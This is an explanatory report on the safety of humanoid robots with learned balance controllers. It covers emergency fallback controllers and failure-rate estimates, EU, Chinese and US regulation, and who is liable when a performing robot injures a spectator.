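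The remaining form of redundancy combines the outputs of several networks by voting, preferably networks that different teams built with different training data. Voting suits person detection better than balance. If one policy would recover by stepping left and another by stepping right, both may be correct, but averaging their commands could make the robot fall.

Containment still works for parts of a biped. A rated circuit can limit the torque in the arms or switch them off, if the robot can keep its balance when they drop. A barrier can protect people from the whole robot, but without one, the balancing policy itself has to maintain the safe state. Ding and colleagues recommend that, until better methods exist, walking speed be limited to what the robot can recover from, and faults in the balancing policy be treated as fall hazards that require physical protection.

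### A simpler controller for emergencies

A developer could keep the trained policy for normal work and add a simpler controller that only brings the robot to a stop. Engineers could write this controller as equations, specify what it must do and review its code. If they left it unchanged when they retrained the policy, evidence about it would accumulate across updates.

This is technically plausible, since the humanoid TOCABI balanced on one leg under a conventional controller in Lee and colleagues' tests. By contrast, Sun and colleagues used a trained policy as the fallback on the G1, and its training did not account for surrounding objects.

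The handover is the hardest part, because the fallback has to take over while the robot can still stop successfully, and Sun and colleagues' monitor only estimates whether a stop would succeed. They propose adding another policy that first steers the robot back to a state from which it can stop, but engineers would then have to rate one more trained component.

Calculating the exact set of safe states isn't a practical alternative, and learned approximations are hard to verify. Lunardi and colleagues describe one common method that needs exponentially more computation as the number of neurons in the network grows. Proving that a robot at rest is safe is much easier, but a robot that must always be able to stop within a short planning period has to move slowly.

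They also describe predictive shielding, which doesn't require this set. Before the main policy's command takes effect, a program simulates what would happen if the fallback took over right afterwards. The command goes ahead only if the simulated robot reaches a known safe state; otherwise, the fallback takes over at once. A balance controller running at 50 Hz would have 20 milliseconds to simulate a stop that can last a second, so the simulation would have to run at least 50 times faster than real time. It would also need an accurate model of the floor. Frequent takeovers would interrupt the robot's work.

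Hardware also limits the rating a robot can reach. A standing biped needs its leg motors, tilt sensor, computer and battery to stay safe, so their failure rates add up. Suppose it has twelve leg motors, each with one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. The motors alone then have a combined rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is too high for level d.

Sitting down greatly reduces this risk. If the fallback can put the robot on the floor in two seconds, and people come within reach only after that, the motors have to work for just two seconds per stop. With one stop an hour, the rate is

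$$1.2 \times 10^{-6} \times \frac{2}{3600} \approx 7 \times 10^{-10}\ \text{per hour}$$

This is well within level e, although it counts only random motor failures during a stop and assumes the robot detects people in time. A simple fallback is therefore much more promising for a robot that sits down before anyone reaches it than for one that has to stand among people.

Either robot would also need a safety-rated onboard computer, which the G1 lacks. Ding and colleagues plan to work towards a certified safety controller on such a computer. The controller would receive the stop command, but the balancing function would still need a safety rating.

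## Laws, mandatory national standards and liability

Performance levels and ISO standards are largely voluntary, so a maker can often sell a humanoid whose balance controller has no safety rating. The EU's binding general machinery rules cover most humanoids, and China is planning mandatory standards specifically for them. The United States has no federal safety rule specific to humanoids and relies on general legal duties and injury lawsuits.

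### What the EU requires before a robot goes on sale

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for machines that companies sell or first use in the European Union. It replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

If a maker follows a harmonised standard (one officially listed by the EU), authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. No published standard for humanoids deals with active balance, so the maker of a two-legged robot has to work directly from the legal requirements. Under Annex III, for example, an interruption of the power supply must not lead to a dangerous situation. An industrial arm can meet this requirement with brakes, but the maker of a two-legged robot would have to show that the robot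 sits down before its battery runs out, or that nobody can be close enough for it to fall on them.

A general-purpose humanoid may not count as a finished machine, because the regulation defines machinery as linked parts joined "for a specific application" and such a robot has no single application. A robot still counts if it lacks only the software for an application its maker foresaw. If the maker foresaw none, it could argue that it sells "partly completed machinery", and the company that adds the software would then be responsible for the finished machine. This could matter for humanoids sold to developers without application software.

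The EU's Machinery Regulation doesn't apply to equipment specific to fairgrounds and amusement parks, or to machinery that moves performers during artistic performances. Neither exclusion seems to fit a dancing humanoid, which is rarely built just for fairgrounds and is itself the performer. The exclusion for household appliances is more of a problem, because a maker might argue that it covers a robot that loads the dishwasher. It applies to domestic appliances that fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. Those directives also require products to be safe, but they lack the Machinery Regulation's specific rules for machine learning.

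At trade fairs and demonstrations, a company may show a robot that doesn't yet comply, as long as a visible sign makes this clear. The company must still take adequate measures to protect people, such as putting up a barrier.

### Which learned controllers need an outside assessment

Under the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, makers may assess the compliance of most machines themselves, but a third party must assess products in six higher-risk categories. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machines with such systems built in, although the third party assesses only those systems, not the whole robot.

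The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. The term could cover only software that keeps learning after sale, or any network whose parameters were adjusted in training. Most deployed models stop learning before sale, so their makers wouldn't need an outside assessment under the narrow reading. That reading fits the words better, since a network that has stopped learning doesn't evolve. But the broad reading makes more sense for safety, because a network that fails to detect a kneeling worker is hardly easier to inspect if it has stopped learning.

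The system must also ensure a safety function, meaning a function that carries out a protective measure against a risk. A network that detects people and triggers a stop clearly does so. A balance controller also does so when it brings the robot to a standing position after a stop command, as in the Siemens work cell, but a maker could describe it as ordinary motion control. The robot might then go on sale after only the maker's own assessment, even though nobody can give a failure rate for the controller that keeps it upright.

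The European Commission could settle this by adding balancing robots to the list. It would have to find that they pose a serious inherent risk and meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing new technologies. Humanoids appear to meet both requirements. However, the Commission must also consider accident data from at least the preceding four years, and there is very little for humanoids.

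Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a robot after its sale takes on the manufacturer's duties, which could affect a rental firm that loads a new martial-arts routine. A change qualifies only if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain kinds of extra protection, such as a device that can't work without changes to the safety control system. A new kick that only requires a plain fence may not qualify. Updates planned by the manufacturer don't qualify, so retraining a balance policy every month wouldn't automatically count.

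### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires risk management, logs and human oversight, among other things, for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These requirements were going to apply to machines alongside the machinery rules. However, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. As a result, most of the Act no longer applies directly to machines. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

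EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety rules in Europe, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, are more critical and describe a "two-year limbo". They imagine a case in which a forklift's AI fails to recognise a worker, the emergency brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

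The high-risk rules for AI in machinery would have been delayed even without the move to Section B, because the same amendments also postponed the rules for AI in other products to 2 August 2028. But the move makes the rules for machinery depend on a text that the Commission has yet to write and that the European Parliament or the Council can block. In the meantime, makers may use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance. Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

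Annex III of the Machinery Regulation already requires self-evolving control systems to allow the recording of safety-related decisions, with the data kept for a year. But these records are for authorities that check compliance, so the rule gives an injured worker no direct right to them.

The new requirements must also reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The reporting duty could be especially useful for humanoids, because the public record of injuries consists mostly of videos and press reports. It is uncertain whether the duty will cover humanoids, because under the AI Act's 2024 wording, AI in a machine is high-risk only if the machine needs a third-party assessment. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen networks, most humanoids could avoid both that assessment and the requirements due in 2028.

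The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A balance controller should meet the second test, even if it is meant solely for automation or convenience. Under a passage in the Omnibus's introduction, such systems have no safety function, but that passage concerns only the first test.

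### China's planned mandatory standards

In China, companies may not make, sell or import products that violate a mandatory national standard. On 2 December 2026, the industry ministry (MIIT) invited comments on nine proposed projects for such standards, in its *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026). Xinhua names three, which would cover the electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design of humanoid robots.

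These are proposals to write standards, so they don't bind anyone yet. Comments are open from 3 to 9 December on whether the projects should go ahead. Approved projects then go through drafting, another round of comments and a technical review, as the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《家用电动干衣机能效限定值及能效等级》等77项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) shows for tumble dryers and other products. An earlier plan, MIIT's *2025年第三批强制性国家标准制修订计划（征求意见稿）* (2025), allows 16 to 18 months for projects on electrical cables, earthing and conveyor belts. If the humanoid projects start in January 2027 and take as long, they will finish between May and July 2028. ISO 25785-1 and the EU's new AI requirements are due at about the same time.

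Xinhua describes only the ethical-design project in detail. The robot would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot, and the user would have to confirm any intimate physical contact. Makers would have to limit excessive emotional companionship and provide a single control that switches off the emotional mode. Other rules would cover consent to data use, encrypted storage of biometric data and the permanent destruction of data when the robot is scrapped.

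Each robot would also carry a unique code that nobody can alter, and the standard would include rules for tracing responsibility. After an accident, investigators could use the code to identify the robot and perhaps its owner. To find the cause, they would also need to know which version of the control policy was running and which command the operator gave.

The mechanical-safety project is the most relevant to kicks and falls. It could set limits on impact force or require a way to interrupt a routine, but neither MIIT's notice nor Xinhua's report describes any such requirement.

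China has already published six other national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an article in Beijing Daily, reports that five set technical requirements and the sixth covers a simulation platform for testing. The standards include a suggested top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. The newspaper calls this limit a safety "red line", but E Lei, who led standards work at the centre that drafted the part on movement, describes the standards as guidance for a young industry.

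The speed limit is sensible but covers only part of the danger. By the earlier rough calculation, a 47 kg H1 walking into someone's chest at 0.5 m/s would produce about 305 to 370 N, still above the 280 N limit for brief contact. A limit on walking speed also doesn't prevent a robot from kicking someone while standing still.

Most of the other published figures are performance requirements, which a robot could meet and still kick a child who walked into its routine. The robot must update its information about its own body at least 200 times a second and calculate whole-body movement within 20 milliseconds. It must also walk stably at 1 m/s or more on flat ground without a load, and succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm.

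The ministry's August draft plan for at least 100 humanoid standards was open for comment until 23 September. Xinhua's Chinese report describes a system that puts urgent needs first and includes capability grades, unique identifiers for robots and assessments of social impact. Reaching 100 standards wouldn't show that any of them limits how hard a robot can hit someone.

Manufacturers have considerable influence on this work. MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) names representatives of Unitree and AgiBot among the deputy chairs, under a chairman from the ministry. These companies know better than almost anyone how their robots fail, but they would also have to pay to meet strict limits. If the committee drafts the mechanical-safety standard, it should therefore include accident investigators and representatives of the public.

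### General duties in the United States

US employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, the workplace regulator, has no specific standard for robots, so it would have to apply this duty and its general rules on machine guarding to a humanoid. To prove a violation of the general duty, OSHA must show that the hazard was recognised and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it. A voluntary standard such as R15.06 can help prove both points. The general duty protects employees but doesn't cover spectators at a show.

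The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates consumer products but generally doesn't approve them before sale. If a company learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, it must tell the commission within 24 hours, and the commission can seek a recall. These rules would probably cover a home humanoid, but they would not cover a robot made and sold only for factories.

State bills may address different dangers. In 2023, Massachusetts legislators proposed a ban on mounting weapons on robots. Such a ban would not cover injuries caused by an unarmed robot falling on or kicking someone.

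### The FCC's listing of foreign robots

The strictest recent US measure on humanoids is about where they are made. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a national security risk (FCC, 2026). An FCC fact sheet defines these devices as mobile robots such as humanoids and quadrupeds (FCC, 2026). New models on the list can't receive the authorisation that almost every electronic device needs before sale in the US.

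The listing follows a finding by an interagency body convened by the White House. The body was concerned about dependence on foreign supply chains, spying through the data that robots collect, and attackers who might "remotely commandeer the robots". The rule applies to foreign production whatever the maker's nationality, although Constantin (2026), in *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears*, argues that China is the real target. The Department of War can exempt a device or a class of devices.

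The FCC listing sets no limits on force, speed or stability, although a hijacked robot could injure someone. A foreign-made humanoid needs an exemption even if it is well secured, but a US-made one can still get authorisation with an insecure radio link. Robots that already have authorisation may still be imported, sold and used, according to DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026). An already authorised G1 can therefore keep performing close to an audience.

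The measure could reduce physical safety later. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* quotes an FCC notice that allows authorised robots to receive updates until at least 1 January 2029. If the FCC doesn't extend that date, a foreign maker might be unable to fix balance software that turns out to let its robots fall too often.

### Who is liable when a robot kicks a spectator

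Suppose a company rents a humanoid robot for a show in an EU country. An operator starts a martial-arts routine, a child climbs over a rope 2 m from it, and the robot kicks the child, much as in the Xinjiang case. The maker is in China, an importer sold the robot in February 2027, and another company supplied the motion-tracking policy.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. The date applies to each individual robot, so two identical humanoids can come under different rules if one was marketed before it and the other after. The directive makes the manufacturer liable without proof of carelessness, but the injured person still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. The organiser and the operator are liable under national law, usually for negligence.

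| Possible defendant | Basis of the claim | What the family would have to prove | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Product Liability Directive | The robot was defective and the defect caused the injury | The robot moved as commanded |
| Importer | Same, because the maker is outside the EU | The same as against the maker | The same as against the maker |
| Policy supplier | Same, as maker of a component | The policy was defective and caused the injury | The supplier may blame the robot maker's design |
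| Organiser or rental firm | National negligence law | It failed to take reasonable care, for instance with the barrier | Parents may share the blame |
| Operator | National negligence law | The operator made a careless mistake that caused the kick | There may have been no time to react |

In the claim against the maker, the main dispute would be whether the robot was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking into account foreseeable use. The family could argue that a robot sold for public shows should detect people or allow the operator to interrupt a kick. The maker could reply that its instructions required a distance of several metres. Those instructions would help its case, but a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe.

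Courts can presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use. This would help someone hit by a robot that suddenly thrashed or left its path. It would be of little use to someone injured by a robot that was performing its routine correctly, which seems to be how most of the known injuries happened.

Other rules could still help the family. If they can show that their claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as control logs and test results, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the robot violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that injury. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely. Asking for the logs early could help, because the maker may not keep them for long.

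A company that sold the robot's control policy can be liable as the maker of a defective component. A developer who released the policy as free open-source software outside any business activity is exempt, but a robot maker that builds it into a commercial product is still liable for it.

The claim against the operator may be weaker than it looks. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers the 2 m from the rope to the robot in 1.25 seconds. If the operator needs half a second to react and the robot takes up to 1.1 seconds to stop, as in the Siemens estimate, the whole process could take 1.6 seconds, which is too long. The better claim would be against whoever put the rope only 2 m from a kicking robot. If the operator had started the routine with the child already within reach, the operator's mistake would be much easier to prove, and the employer would usually be liable for it.

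If the robot was also defective, the missing barrier wouldn't reduce what the maker owes the family. After paying, the maker could try to recover part of the money from the organiser. A court could reduce the compensation if the child's parents were at fault, but it is easy to foresee that a young child might climb over a rope.

In China, where the known kicks happened, the Civil Code lets an injured person claim compensation for a defective product from either the producer or the seller, without proving negligence. Shopping malls and event organisers also have a duty to protect visitors. The rental firm in Linyi said its robot couldn't interrupt a routine in time. That supports a claim that the design was defective, but it could also count against the firm if the firm knew about the problem before the show and still relied on a cordon.

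In the United States, injury claims would mostly come under state law. Many states require a plaintiff who alleges a design defect to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A lower-torque show mode or a working interrupt command could be that alternative, if an expert can show that the robot would still keep its balance. A spectator could also sue the organiser for negligence. An injured employee usually receives workers' compensation instead of suing the employer, but can still sue the robot's maker.
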